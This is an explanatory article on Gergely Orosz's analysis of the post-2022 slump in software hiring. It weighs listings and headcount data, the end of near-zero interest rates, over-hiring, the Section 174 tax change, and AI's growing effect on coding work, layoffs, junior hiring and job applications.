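# Gergely Orosz on whether AI caused the slump in software hiring

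## How far did software hiring fall, and how does Orosz measure it?

Gergely Orosz writes The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry for engineers and their managers. Since 2022 he has followed the slump in software hiring, a fall in advertised jobs and recruitment that began around the middle of that year. He thinks that the end of near-zero interest rates caused most of the slump, that over-hiring during the pandemic and a US tax change made it worse, and that AI has been a smaller factor.

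Orosz worked in the software industry before he wrote about its job market. On the Pragmatic Engineer blog, he describes four years at Uber in Amsterdam, where he ran mobile, web and backend teams, and earlier jobs at Skyscanner, Skype and J.P. Morgan. He says the newsletter of the same name has more than a million readers. He works more like a journalist than a labour economist, getting figures from companies that track jobs and comparing them with what recruiters and managers tell him. For *State of the software engineering job market in 2025*, an issue from September of that year, he talked with nearly 100 people who were hiring or looking for work.

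### The boom and the fall

The slump followed a boom. Orosz reported in September 2021 that hiring managers on every continent were struggling to find candidates, and in November that companies were giving raises of 5–30% outside the normal pay cycle. A year later, in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Scoop*, he judged the second half of 2021 to have been the hottest tech jobs market in at least a decade.

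Job listings kept climbing for a few more months. Listings for software developers on Indeed, the largest jobs site in the US, peaked in late February 2022 at more than double their level two years earlier, according to The FRED Blog's *Was there a tech-hiring bubble?*, a post from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Orosz usually places the peak in mid-2022, which is a little late for the peak itself but about when the fall became obvious. In July 2022 Indeed Hiring Lab (2022), the site's economic research arm, noted marked declines in software development listings, while listings across the whole US economy were still 53.5% above their pre-pandemic level. In tech centres such as San Jose, San Francisco and Seattle, listings had dropped 8.4% in four weeks.

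Layoffs came next. In January 2023 Google announced 12,000 job cuts and Microsoft 10,000. According to the FRED Blog, layoffs between April and December 2022 rose 65.5% in the information industry, which includes much of the tech sector, and 26% among all nonfarm workers. Orosz wrote in *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (February 2025) that the number of software engineers fell in 2023 for the first time in 20 years.

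Employment fell far less than hiring did. Indeed Hiring Lab's *The US Tech Hiring Freeze Continues* (2025) compares Indeed's listings with official employment figures for computer and mathematical occupations, a broader group than software development. Employment in those occupations fell 2% in 2024 but was still 19% above its 2019 level, compared with 2.4% employment growth across the whole economy. Most people who had tech jobs kept them, and the slump hurt people trying to enter the field or change jobs.

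### Three kinds of data

Orosz uses an index of job listings from Indeed, a count of openings from TrueUp, and headcount figures from Workforce.ai. These measure different things, and some of the confusion about the job market comes from mistaking one for another.

Indeed's index has the widest coverage. The site carries job ads that employers post directly, collects others from company career pages and recruitment software, and removes duplicates. According to Indeed Hiring Lab's *Job Postings Tracker*, the lab's economists take a seven-day average of the listings visible on the site, adjust it for seasonal swings, and scale it so that 1 February 2020 equals 100. A reading of 65 means 35% fewer listings than on that date. Orosz takes the series from FRED, the St. Louis Fed's public data site, which republishes it.

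The index does not show how many jobs are available. Indeed Hiring Lab warns that an advertisement may stay up after the job is filled, that one advertisement can represent several vacancies, and that some vacancies never appear online. The index also measures the stock of listings, which depends on both how many jobs employers advertise and how long each advertisement stays up. If companies post jobs at the same rate but take twice as long to fill them, the stock doubles without any increase in hiring. This is a practical concern because hiring managers told Orosz in 2025 that they were taking longer to fill positions.

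TrueUp counts openings at a selected group of more than 9,000 companies worldwide: Big Tech (Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft), other publicly traded technology companies, and well-known startups. Orosz says these employers can pay in the top two tiers of his three-tier model of engineering salaries. The count is a good gauge of demand at companies many of his readers would like to work for, but it leaves out most of the banks, retailers, hospitals and small firms that also employ developers.

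Workforce.ai uses professional profiles, like those on LinkedIn, to estimate how many people a company employs in a given role. Its maker, Live Data Technologies, had already supplied figures for The Pragmatic Engineer's *State of the software engineering job market in 2024* (2024). Workforce.ai is the only one of Orosz's sources that estimates employment, so it can show whether a company that advertises many jobs is growing or only replacing people who leave. Its estimates can be wrong because people update their profiles late or never, and use different titles for similar work.

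### The low point of early 2025

Orosz set out the listings data most fully in *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?*. US listings for software developers stood at 65% of their early-2020 level and were still falling, down 8% on the year before. The 2022 peak had been about 3.5 times as high as the current level, or roughly 228 on Indeed's scale, where early 2020 is 100. Listings had therefore fallen about 71% from the peak, but only about a third from the last normal month before the pandemic.

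Orosz's post gives the starting point as January 2020 in one place and February 2020 in another, and the drop as 35% in some lines and 34% in one. According to the series page on FRED, Indeed sets the index at 100 on 1 February 2020. Indeed revises past readings when it changes its seasonal adjustment. The reading for 7 February 2025 is now 66.04, a fall of 34%, so either of Orosz's percentages is close enough.

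To see whether software was unusual, Orosz ran the same five-year comparison for other fields.

| Listings on Indeed | Change, early 2020 to February 2025 |
|---|---|
| Construction | +25% |
| Accounting | +24% |
| Electrical engineering | +20% |
| All jobs | +10% |
| Banking and finance | −7% |
| Sales | −8% |
| Hospitality and tourism | −18% |
| Marketing | −19% |
| Software development | −34% |

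Hiring for other office work had weakened too, so it is hard to treat the slump as peculiar to programming. But software listings had fallen the most, after also rising the most. Software was the only field in Orosz's comparison where listings more than doubled in 2022, and no field but banking came close. Canada's curve was almost identical to the American one, and listings in Britain and France had dropped similarly. Of the six countries, only Australia still had developer listings at or above their 2020 level.

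Orosz checked the index's coverage by searching Indeed for jobs at Microsoft. He found 663 in total, while Microsoft's own site listed more than 1,000 with the word "software" in them, so Indeed was missing at least a third of Microsoft's openings. He also had trouble finding startup jobs on Indeed that the startup investor Y Combinator listed on its own job board. He concluded that the index probably showed the direction of the change correctly but tracked both startups and Big Tech poorly.

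Because the index compares Indeed's listings with its own earlier ones, the jobs Indeed misses distort the trend only if they make up a larger share of software jobs than they did in 2020. Orosz thought there was a fair chance of that, because employers may have been turning away from the site or blocking it from copying their listings, but he had no earlier count of Microsoft's jobs to compare with his 663. The following week, in The Pragmatic Engineer's *State of the startup and scaleup hiring markets*, he asked specialist recruiters about the figures. Asher Hoffman of Coastal Recruiting, which finds engineers for young venture-funded companies, said the firm had more positions to fill in 2024 than ever before. His account covers one niche, and a recruiter can be busy because a rival has closed, but it fits the suspicion that Indeed covers startups poorly.

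### Why TrueUp and Indeed disagree

TrueUp's count is much more encouraging than Indeed's index, with engineering openings at top companies rising since March 2023. This is partly because the two measures start at different points. March 2023 was close to the bottom, after the steepest part of the fall, whereas Indeed's index compares openings with their level before the boom. Lenny Rachitsky (2026) used the same TrueUp data in *State of the tech job market*, written for a newsletter on product management and tech careers, and found engineering openings up 43% since the start of 2023. If openings had first dropped by 60%, for example, a 43% rise would bring them back to only 57% of the peak.

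The starting point cannot be the whole explanation, because the two series moved in opposite directions over nearly the same months. Rachitsky reports that openings at tech companies grew 29% through 2024, while Orosz reports that Indeed's developer listings fell 8% in the year to February 2025. The remaining difference must come mainly from coverage, since TrueUp tracks tech companies worldwide and the Indeed series tracks all kinds of employers in one country. Leading tech companies may have started to advertise again while ordinary employers kept cutting back, or Indeed may have been capturing fewer listings from the companies that were recovering. Both could be true, and neither series can be used to separate the two effects.

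### A partial recovery, then a stall

In September 2025, Orosz reported a slow, steady rise in openings on TrueUp and renewed hiring at Big Tech over the previous 12 months. Apple, Amazon, Oracle, TikTok, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft were among the companies with the most open positions. There were almost as many openings at senior level as at the middle and entry levels, although one would normally expect far fewer senior openings.

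Indeed's index took longer to start rising. In January 2026, Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) put US software listings only 0.8% above their level a year earlier and 31.8% below February 2020. Over the same year, listings for all jobs fell 5.9%. Software listings then grew faster, and on 1 May 2026 Indeed's software index reached 72.14, about 9% above the revised figure for early February 2025. In a mid-2026 analysis, Indeed Hiring Lab reported a larger gain of almost 15%, but measured it from 24 February 2025, when the index was evidently nearer 63. Software listings were still more than a quarter below their February 2020 level, while listings for all jobs had returned to theirs.

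The rebound between May 2025 and May 2026 was narrow. Senior roles made up 71% of the increase and jobs with AI in the title made up 37%, with some jobs counted in both groups.

Orosz returned to the subject in a two-part survey of the 2026 market, with data through May. In the first part, he found that openings at top companies had risen about 20% in a year. Developer listings on Indeed had risen in the US and Britain, stayed flat in Canada, and fallen in Germany and France. Indeed Hiring Lab found a similar split in software's share of all listings, which was growing in most large developed economies except Germany and France.

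The headcount data in that first part are less encouraging, with engineering headcount down slightly over two years at both Microsoft and Amazon. Orosz describes the two companies as growing slowly, which is inconsistent with his figures, and the figures are the better guide. A company can have one of the longest lists of vacancies in the industry and still end up with fewer engineers if it replaces only some of those who leave.

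Two weeks later, Orosz (2026) reported in *State of the software engineering job market in 2026, part 2* that software engineering openings at top companies had grown by 7% in the past year, less than the 20% he gave in the first part. Openings in AI engineering, the building of products on top of AI models, had grown by 60%. The 7% may be lower because it leaves out AI engineering, while the 20% includes it. If so, most of the growth at these companies was in a specialism that barely existed as a job title when the slump began, and demand for other software engineers was nearly flat.

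Later figures point the same way. In March 2026, Rachitsky found engineering openings at their highest in years (*State of the product job market in early 2026*, 2026), but in a follow-up on 10 November he concluded that demand for engineers had stalled. Openings grew 29% through 2024 and 15% through 2025, but only 2.5% in the latest year, and there were fewer in November than in March. The first two increases compound to 48%, but Rachitsky's total increase since January 2024 is 44%, so openings fell slightly during 2026.

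Rachitsky's second dataset, from Live Data Technologies, counts people who started jobs. US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the 12 months to April 2026, less than half the 2022 peak of 239,000, and the number has fallen every year since that peak. Since January 2024, openings have risen 44% while hires have fallen 17%. Rachitsky thinks this gap means that good engineers have become harder to hire. It could also mean that companies leave advertisements up longer or have become choosier, and some of it may arise because the openings are worldwide while the hires are only in the US. Rachitsky sees one hopeful sign for engineers in openings for tech recruiters, whom companies take on when they plan to hire, which are up nearly 300% since mid-2023.

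## How do interest rates, over-hiring and a tax change explain the fall?

Orosz's main explanation for the slump is the end of the zero-interest-rate period (ZIRP), when central banks kept their rates at or near zero. He set it out in *The end of 0% interest rates* (2024), a four-part newsletter series, and in *What is Old is New Again* (2024), the written version of a conference talk. He credits Matt Levine, a Bloomberg columnist, with the basic idea. He says he doubted at first that startups could depend so directly on interest rates.

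Near-zero interest rates have been rare. By Orosz's count, the US has had about 11 and a half years of rates at or below 1% since 1955, and 11 of those came after the financial crisis of 2008. The Federal Reserve raised rates to around 2% between 2017 and 2019, then cut them again when the pandemic began. Inflation reached a 40-year high in 2022, and by mid-2023 the Fed had raised its rate from almost zero to about 5%. Central banks in Britain, Canada and the euro area also raised theirs.

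### From central bank rates to hiring

When a central bank raises its rate, new government bonds usually pay more as well. Orosz uses the 10-year US Treasury note, a loan to the US government that pays interest every six months and returns the original sum after ten years. It yielded 0.5–0.7% a year in 2020 and 4–5% in 2023. An investor who put in $1,000 and spent the interest as it came would earn:

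| Bought in | Yield | Interest per year | Interest over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.5–0.7% | $5–7 | $50–70 |
| 2023 | 4–5% | $40–50 | $400–500 |

Orosz describes this as an almost tenfold rise in risk-free returns. That is true of the move from 0.5% to 5%, but the move from 0.7% to 4% is a little under sixfold.

Venture capital (VC) firms compete with these bonds for money from large investors such as pension funds. They put the money into startups, many of which fail. Suppose a venture fund turns $1,000 into $1,500 over ten years. In 2020 that would have beaten the Treasury note by at least $430. In 2023 an investor could have earned the same $500 from a note yielding 5%, with almost no risk, so investors had much less reason to choose the fund.

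Venture firms also found it harder to pay their investors back. They make much of their profit when a startup first sells its shares on the stock market. Dozens of tech companies did so in 2021, but Orosz counts none in 2022 and only three in 2023 (Arm, Instacart and Klaviyo). By early 2024, venture investment was back at its 2018 level.

A startup that loses money pays some of its wages with investors' money. If it cannot count on raising more, it has to spend less or start making a profit, and salaries are usually its largest cost. Orosz gives the example of Fast, a payments startup that hired many engineers to build systems that could handle billions of dollars. Fast processed about $30 million a year at its peak. It spent $100 million, mostly on salaries, and shut down in 2022.

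According to Orosz, venture-funded companies and Big Tech often used to hire before they needed people, while companies without outside investors waited as long as they could. He expected more companies to start waiting, and to choose technology that needs fewer people. His example is a product built by a team of five, with separate specialists for the web, iPhone and Android, that a team of three could build using one set of tools.

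Such changes can cut hiring sharply without many layoffs. A company with 100 engineers that loses ten a year and wants to grow by 20 would have to hire 30. If it stopped growing, it would hire only ten, so its hiring would fall by two-thirds without any layoffs. This helps explain why software job listings fell much further than employment.

### How strong is the evidence on rates?

Economists have found the first part of this chain in older data. Ma and Zimmermann (2023), in *Monetary Policy and Innovation*, estimate that after an unexpected rate rise of one percentage point, VC investment falls by about 25% over the next one to three years, while companies' spending on research and development falls by only 1–3%. The data run from 1969 to 2007, according to *Monetary Policy, Interest Rates, and Innovation Spending*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. The estimates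 therefore don't cover the zero-rate period, and they don't measure the hiring of engineers.

The order of the layoffs also fits this explanation. Orosz points out that many of the companies that cut staff in the spring and autumn of 2022 were losing money. Those companies were the most exposed when funding became scarce. Large profitable companies followed, starting with Meta, which cut 11,000 people in November.

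Rates also rose by about two points between 2017 and 2019, yet Ma and Zimmermann show VC investment growing by about 20% a year from 2012 to 2021, then falling by about 30% a year. The earlier rise in rates was smaller and slower than the later one, which may be why it affected investment less, but something else must also have been driving investment. Orosz suggests it was smartphones and cloud computing, which arrived at about the same time as near-zero rates and gave startups a huge new market and cheap computing power. Both technologies were mature by the 2020s, so some of the slowdown might have happened even if rates had stayed low.

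In February 2025, Orosz wrote that interest rate changes "explain most of the drop" in software listings. He judged this from the timing and from how rates affect hiring, and did not calculate a share for each cause. In the same post, he admitted that rates do not explain why highly profitable companies like Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google slowed their hiring and made large layoffs. These companies can pay their engineers out of revenue even when venture capital is scarce.

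### Over-hiring

Orosz uses over-hiring to fill this gap. Companies recruited at a record pace in 2021 and 2022, so they may still have had enough engineers in 2025, and some may have been wary of hiring too fast again. He offers this as a possibility and is less confident about it than about the effect of interest rates.

As evidence, he compares software with banking and finance, where the hiring boom was nearly as large. Listings there also ended up below their early-2020 level, which suggests that a hiring boom can leave a field weak for years. But they fell only slightly below it, while software listings were down by about a third. If the size of the boom determined the size of the fall, banking should have done much worse. Interest rates also affect banks differently, since higher rates reduce mortgage lending and company takeovers, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of over-hiring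 from that of rates.

Orosz's own account of Big Tech also casts doubt on over-hiring as an explanation. The companies justified their layoffs in early 2023 by saying they had hired too many people during the pandemic. In his 2024 talk, Orosz noted that they were still making mass layoffs at the start of that year "despite not having overhired" and while earning record profits. If they had already got rid of the surplus by then, it cannot explain why they were hiring slowly in 2025.

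Over-hiring and interest rates are hard to tell apart because low rates helped to fund the hiring boom. Data on individual companies could help. If over-hiring was the main cause, the companies that grew fastest in 2021 and 2022 should have cut back most, even if they had plenty of cash. If interest rates mattered more, the largest cuts should have come at companies that relied on outside money, even if they had grown slowly. The timing of a recovery could also help to distinguish them. A surplus of staff shrinks as people leave, so if over-hiring was the main cause, hiring should recover within a few years even if rates stay high. Orosz's listings data cannot separate the two causes, because they sort jobs by occupation and country and do not show how each employer was funded or how fast it had grown.

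A rich company can hire rapidly and then lay off staff without near-zero interest rates, as Meta did. *State of the software engineering job market in 2026* (Orosz, 2026) reports that Meta increased its headcount by nearly 20% in the two years from May 2024, long after the zero-rate period had ended, and then laid off 10% of its staff.

Interest rates may also affect Big Tech more than Orosz's admission implies. A company can compare a project that it expects to earn $100 in ten years with putting money into bonds. At an interest rate of 0.5%, that $100 is worth about $95 today, and at 5% about $61. Higher rates therefore make long-term projects less attractive even to a company that never borrows. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer and blogger, similarly says companies had little reason to refuse their engineers' favourite projects when rates were zero, and have since moved the money to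 a few bets that executives care about. On this view, low rates partly caused Big Tech's over-hiring, and the end of low rates exposed it.

### The Section 174 tax change

The third cause is a change to Section 174 of the US tax code. A company normally pays tax on its revenue minus its costs, including the wages it paid that year. From the 2022 tax year, US companies had to spread the deduction for software developers' pay over five years, or 15 years for work done abroad. Accountants call this amortization and normally use it for things like servers that last several years.

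Congress had passed the change in 2017 as part of a large tax cut. Delayed tax rises like this one helped the law meet Senate budget rules, and most experts expected Congress to cancel or postpone it before it took effect. Talks on a repeal failed in December 2022. Many accountants had not warned their clients, so small companies found out when they prepared their tax returns in 2023.

In *Will US companies hire fewer engineers due to Section 174?*, Orosz (2024) gives the example of a company with $1 million in revenue and five engineers who each earned $200,000. It had no other costs and made no profit, so it owed no tax under the old rule. Under the new rule, it could deduct only 10% of the engineers' pay in the first year, instead of 20%, because the five-year period started halfway through the tax year. The company therefore had a taxable profit of $900,000 and owed $189,000 at the 21%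 corporate rate. It had already spent all its revenue on wages, so it had to borrow the money or dismiss an engineer.

The table extends this example beyond the first year. The figures for later years are not from Orosz and assume constant revenue and payroll and no tax credits.

| Year | Pay it can deduct | Taxable profit | Tax at 21% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $900,000 | $189,000 |
| 2 | $300,000 | $700,000 | $147,000 |
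| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $105,000 |
| 4 | $700,000 | $300,000 | $63,000 |
| 5 | $900,000 | $100,000 | $21,000 |
| 6 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |

Taxable profit falls by $200,000 a year until the last step, because each year the company can also deduct part of earlier years' pay. By year six the tax bills have stopped, but the company has paid $525,000 without ever making a profit. Orosz says the tax evens out over five years, which is true of the yearly bill, but the company gets the $525,000 back only if it later spends less on developers and still has profits against which to use the old deductions. A company that keeps adding engineers never reaches the zero in the last row, because its deductions always lag behind its payroll.

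Small companies close to break-even suffered most, because they owed tax on profits they had not made. One told Orosz that it would have reported a $90,000 loss for 2022 under the old rules but had to pay tax on a profit of $1 million. Startups with very large losses often still had no taxable profit, so the change made little difference to them. Rich companies could afford the extra tax. Microsoft paid an additional $4.8 billion in 2023, when its profit was $72 billion. The change had little effect on Google, because it was already spreading most of its software costs voluntarily.

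The tax change reduced research spending. Cowx, Lester and Nessa (2024), in *The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D*, measured its effect using the fact that the rule reached some companies sooner than others, because their tax years start in different months. The affected companies' cash tax rates rose by 11.9 percentage points on average. R&D spending fell at companies that operated only in the US, did a lot of research or were short of money. Among the most research-intensive companies, it fell by $12.2 billion in the first year.

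That figure covers all kinds of research, so it does not show how many software jobs were lost. Orosz cites policy analyst Alex Muresianu's estimate of about 20,000 full-time software engineering jobs. Rachitsky's figures show US companies hiring about 126,000 fewer software engineers a year than at the 2022 peak. Jobs lost and yearly hires are different measures, but the comparison suggests that the tax change had too small an effect to be the main cause.

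### Why Orosz ranks the tax change below interest rates

The business news site Quartz gave the tax change more weight. In June 2025 it argued that the new rule had contributed to mass layoffs, and noted that half a million tech workers had lost their jobs since it took effect. Orosz had warned about the Section 174 change more than a year earlier, but he responded by adding a note to his article saying that the end of near-zero interest rates was the more likely cause.

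One of his reasons is timing, but he dates the rule to July 2022 in one post and to 2023 in another. According to the *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2025), the official publication of the US tax authority, the rule covered tax years that began after 31 December 2021. Companies that use the calendar year normally file by 15 April, so their first returns under the new rule were due in April 2023.

Orosz wrote in February 2025 that the effect of the tax change would show only from early 2024, which is about a year too late. The tax bills could have added to the layoffs and weak hiring of 2023. But software listings were already falling quickly by the summer of 2022, when most companies still expected Congress to cancel the change, so his argument holds for the start of the slump.

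He also points out that listings fell by similar amounts in Britain and France, where companies do not pay tax under Section 174. This is good evidence, although the rule could have reduced some hiring there, because US companies employ developers in both countries and the rule treated foreign work more harshly than work done in the US. But most employers there are not American, so the rule could hardly have caused falls as large as those in the US.

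Interest rates fit the international pattern better, though not perfectly, because they rose in all these countries. Australia's central bank also raised rates steeply, yet developer listings there had not dropped below their 2020 level.

### The 2025 reversal and Orosz's forecast

In July 2025, Congress restored the immediate deduction for developers who work in the US but kept the 15-year rule for work done abroad. Orosz told readers that companies could refile their 2022 to 2024 returns and claim back the extra tax. According to the IRS, only businesses with average yearly receipts of up to $31 million can do that. Larger companies can deduct what remains of their past US costs over one or two years, starting with the 2025 tax year.

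Orosz predicted that US companies would hire more people at home and fewer abroad. The 15-year rule was already meant to encourage this, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax Treatment of Research Expenses*, but until 2025 it made little difference to a company's first-year tax. In Orosz's example, the company owed $189,000 with its engineers in the US and would have owed $203,000 with all of them abroad, because it could have deducted only a thirtieth of their pay that year. Since the reversal, it owes nothing if they work in the US but still owes $203,000 if they work abroad. This gives companies a strong incentive to hire in the US, although they may still save money by hiring where salaries are much lower.

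In 2026, software listings rose in the US but fell in Germany and France, which fits the forecast but doesn't prove it. Listings also rose in Britain, though the tax rule should have discouraged American employers from hiring there. India, Britain and Canada were still among the leading locations for jobs at top tech companies. Orosz attributed the pattern to company caution rather than tax. He thought American companies were hiring more, mostly in the US and to some extent in Britain, while companies headquartered in Europe were more cautious. Indeed Hiring Lab suggests instead that English-speaking countries may have been quicker to adopt AI coding agents. A better test would check whether the same American companies hired a smaller share of their engineers abroad after July 2025.

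## How much of the slump has Orosz put down to AI, and how has that changed?

Orosz has never put a number on AI's share of the slump. He left AI out of his early explanations, and in February 2025 he wrote that it contributed "somewhat". Since then he has concluded that AI can write most code, and he has described how Meta planned deep cuts because of it. But his newer claims are mostly about 2026, and he still blames the original fall mainly on interest rates.

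He makes four claims about AI, each with different consequences for jobs. If AI does the work of engineers, companies need fewer of them to build the same software. If companies only expect AI to do the work, they may hire less even if it can't. AI can also change which engineers companies want without changing how many they want. And it can make it harder for employers and applicants to find each other, which slows hiring even when there are plenty of jobs.

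### 2022 to 2024: no role for AI

In October 2022, Orosz (2022) went through the reasons for the slowdown company by company in *The Big Tech Hiring Slowdown Is Here and it will Hurt*. Meta's revenue was down while its workforce had grown sharply to 87,314. Google's results were somewhat disappointing, and Microsoft's business was good but not great. His summary of the causes does not mention AI. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, about nine months after software job listings peaked, so it cannot have started the slump, though it could have prolonged it.

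Orosz got one important forecast wrong that year. He repeatedly wrote that layoffs at Meta were unlikely, based on his own analysis and what Meta's engineers told him, but in November Meta made the first mass layoffs in its history. The Pragmatic Engineer acknowledges the mistake on a page about its record. His later writing on AI could have the same weakness, because he still relies on company finances and conversations with engineers to work out why executives cut jobs, and engineers may not know what executives are planning.

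By 2024 Orosz was treating AI as a possible technological revolution, but he still explained the slump by interest rates. In the written version of his conference talk, he asked whether AI might bring another boom and compared it with cloud computing and smartphones. He thought AI, once it became cheaper, could make companies more efficient, as cloud computing had. But he thought that AI, unlike smartphones, did not give startups a free new way to reach customers, and it had arrived when interest rates were high.

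### February 2025: AI contributes "somewhat"

In *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?*, Orosz considered AI as a cause of weak hiring. He thought large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, suited programming unusually well. They can learn from a huge amount of working code, and developers can catch many of their mistakes by running and testing the code. In his survey the year before, about 75% of engineers said they used an AI coding tool.

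Even so, he doubted that companies were hiring less because they expected AI to make their existing engineers more productive. "I don't really buy this logic," he wrote, although he could see why several companies might slow or pause hiring while they gathered more data. Yet near the end of the post he wrote, "I'm sure that LLMs contribute somewhat to the stalling in developer hiring." He reasoned that large companies had heard so many claims about AI and productivity that they had decided to "wait and see".

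These statements are hard to reconcile, since a company that waits to see whether AI will make its engineers more productive is already hiring less because of what AI might do. The best reading is that Orosz thought companies were unsure about the gains and doubted they were counting on them. Suppose a company planned to hire 30 engineers but thinks it might need only 20 because of AI. It could hire 20 now and decide about the other ten next year, since hiring more people later is easier than dismissing them. Its hiring would fall by a third this year even if AI turned out to save no work. In that case it would hire the other ten later, so the effect should be temporary.

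Orosz's main example was Salesforce, which makes software for sales and customer service. The company said it planned to keep its number of engineers flat because AI tools had made them 30% more productive. Orosz noted that Salesforce sells an AI product, Agentforce, and so benefits from making AI sound effective. But it was also hiring 1,000 more salespeople, which suggested to him that the gain was real and that Salesforce might be building software faster than it could sell it. He added that if it needed so many people to sell its products, it might be building the wrong ones.

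If Salesforce's own figure of a 30% productivity gain is right, 1,000 engineers could do the work of 1,300, and the company could build much more software without adding engineers. But the new sales jobs show only that Salesforce had money to spend. It might have stopped adding engineers because it already had enough.

Orosz also pointed to companies that did well with few engineers. Linear, whose software helps teams plan their work, had 25 engineers and more than 10,000 companies as customers, and the social network Bluesky had 13 engineers and over 30 million users. He thought small teams could now do so much mainly because some programming languages let the same person work on every part of a product, with AI as a further help.

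Orosz did not expect AI to shrink the industry. He thought that if software became cheaper to build, companies would want more of it, and that people who could not code but had built programs with AI would later pay developers to fix and extend them. His prediction depends on how fast demand grows. If engineers become 30% more productive, companies have to want 30% more software to keep the same number employed.

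### Amazon's layoffs

In late 2025, Amazon announced 14,000 job cuts. In a memo to staff, it called AI the most transformative technology since the internet and said the company had to become leaner. Orosz wrote in *The Pulse*, his column on industry news, that he did not believe either AI or leanness was the real reason.

He thought Amazon had probably removed surplus managers in its 2023 layoffs. In Washington State, only 20% of the people losing their jobs this time were managers, while 25% were software engineers. He also rejected the idea that Amazon needed the money for AI data centres. He estimated that the cuts would save $2–4 billion, less than half the $11 billion cost of Project Rainier, a huge AI computing system that Amazon had just announced. This comparison understates the savings, which recur every year and would cover the whole cost in three to six years. But Amazon had $93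 billion in reserves, so it could have paid for the project without cutting anyone.

Orosz quoted Arne Knudson, a former Amazon software manager with a degree in AI, who doubted that AI tools were accurate enough to replace the workers but said he could be wrong. Orosz himself bet that Amazon expected shoppers to spend less. He cited falling visits to the restaurant chain Chipotle and job cuts at the delivery company UPS, but these are weak evidence of what Amazon's executives were thinking.

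In January 2026, Amazon cut another 16,000 jobs. In *The Pulse #161*, Orosz (2026) called these cuts and a 15% layoff at Pinterest "quarterly-driven", because both came just before the companies reported their earnings. The earnings reports could explain the timing of the cuts, but not why Amazon wanted fewer people.

### AI starts to write most of the code

Orosz's view of what AI could do changed sharply over the winter of 2025–26. *When AI writes almost all code, what happens to software engineering?* (Orosz, 2026) describes how he used the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI to add features to his newsletter's own software, sometimes from his phone, and found that AI could write about 90% of his code. He had been sceptical when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in March 2025 how much code AI would soon write. He now thought AI would write 90% or more of the code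 for many developers and teams during 2026, probably starting with young startups and new projects.

Writing 90% of the code is much less than doing 90% of an engineer's job. Orosz still told the AI what to build and reviewed the result, and he called his tasks low-risk. If an engineer spends 12 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and AI does 90% of that work, the engineer saves just under 11 hours, or 27% of the week, minus the time spent checking the AI's work.

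Orosz expected some skills to lose value, including knowing several programming languages, building quick prototypes, reorganising old code and carrying out small, well-described tasks. He also doubted that startups would keep hiring separate developers for the part of a product that users see (the frontend) and the systems behind it. But he did not expect engineers as a whole to lose out, and he headed the essay's next section "software engineers more valuable than before". In March, Orosz (2026) wrote in *What will the Staff Engineer role look like in 2027 and beyond?* that demand for staff engineers, who rank above senior engineers, could be higher than ever.

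Some of the work Orosz has since described AI doing might never have been done otherwise. In August, he reported in *The Pulse* that Asana, a maker of project-management software, had used AI to replace an outdated testing tool in two weeks. He thought the company would have kept putting off the work without AI. In such cases, AI lets a company build more without removing anyone's job. In September, he covered experiments at Linear and Anthropic in which AI fixed bugs automatically. The results were better than anyone might have expected, but people still had to review the code.

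Orosz had gained respect for AI's coding, but he still did not accept every company's explanation for its layoffs. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut about 4,000 jobs, and its co-founder Jack Dorsey said AI let it do more with fewer people, according to Bloomberg's *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026). Orosz (2026) put the phrase "not due to AI" in his headline on the cuts in *The Pulse*, but he put it in quotation marks, so it is unclear whether the judgement was his own.

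A week later Orosz corrected his claim that Block made no job cuts between 2022 and 2025. It had laid people off in January 2024 and March 2025. The error matters because a company that had never trimmed its pandemic workforce would have an obvious surplus to cut, but Block had already made cuts twice. By September, he was listing Block among companies with "major AI-related layoffs". He may have changed his mind, or he may have meant only that Block blamed AI.

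When the software company Atlassian cut 10% of its staff in March, it said it wanted to invest the savings in AI, and Orosz asked whether there was more to it. If Atlassian's explanation was true, people lost their jobs because the company wanted to spend their salaries on AI, whether or not AI could do any of their work.

### Which engineers companies want

In September 2025, Orosz wrote in *The Pulse #145* that US companies seemed to be hiring fewer young developers. Two months later, he reported in *Tech jobs market 2025, part 3* that recruitment platforms were seeing a "junior rebound". But in June 2026 he published figures showing that recent graduates made up one in ten engineering hires at larger US tech companies in 2025, down from nearly three in ten in 2023. A growing share of the graduates hired came from the top 20 universities for computer science. The rebound might have been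 at smaller companies, or it might have been a small rise after a large fall.

AI could be part of the reason, since beginners often do the small, well-described tasks that Orosz thinks AI does well. But companies can also be choosier when many experienced engineers are looking for work. Large tech companies have been taking on fewer engineering interns since 2022, before AI could write much of their code, so something else must have started that decline.

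The June survey also found that mobile and frontend job titles were becoming less common on sites like LinkedIn. Orosz had predicted in January that AI would make specialists less necessary, but in 2024 he had also predicted that companies would save money by choosing tools that need fewer specialists. The decline fits both predictions, so it does not show how much AI contributed.

Openings for AI engineers have grown far faster than those for other software engineers. Demand has also risen steeply for forward deployed engineers, who work directly with customers to adapt a product for them. In January, Orosz described a product manager who got an engineering job because he had spent 2,500 hours building things with AI, and a startup that searched for a junior AI engineer for two months without finding one.

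In the first part of his 2026 survey, Orosz asked whether AI engineering was replacing other software hiring. This can't be answered from the growth rates alone. A company might advertise for an AI engineer instead of an ordinary developer, which raises AI openings but leaves the total unchanged, or it might get extra money for an AI project and add the job to its usual hiring. Distinguishing the two would require knowing what each company would have advertised without the AI work.

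### AI-written applications

In December 2024, Orosz reported that AI was making cover letters redundant. By July 2026, its effect on recruitment was much worse. *Tech jobs market in 2026, part 3* (Orosz, 2026) drew on conversations with more than 50 hiring managers, engineers and engineering leaders. Employers said they could not find experienced engineers, while experienced engineers said employers ignored their applications.

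Mike Julian, who runs the software company DuckBill, said it received about 1,000 applications a day, of which perhaps two were relevant. He had mostly stopped reading them and hired through people he knew or by contacting engineers on LinkedIn. Other managers said applicants used AI to write impressive résumés that did not match their experience, or to answer questions during remote interviews. Some candidates were not who they claimed to be. When employers stop reading applications, good applicants get no reply unless someone at the company can recommend them.

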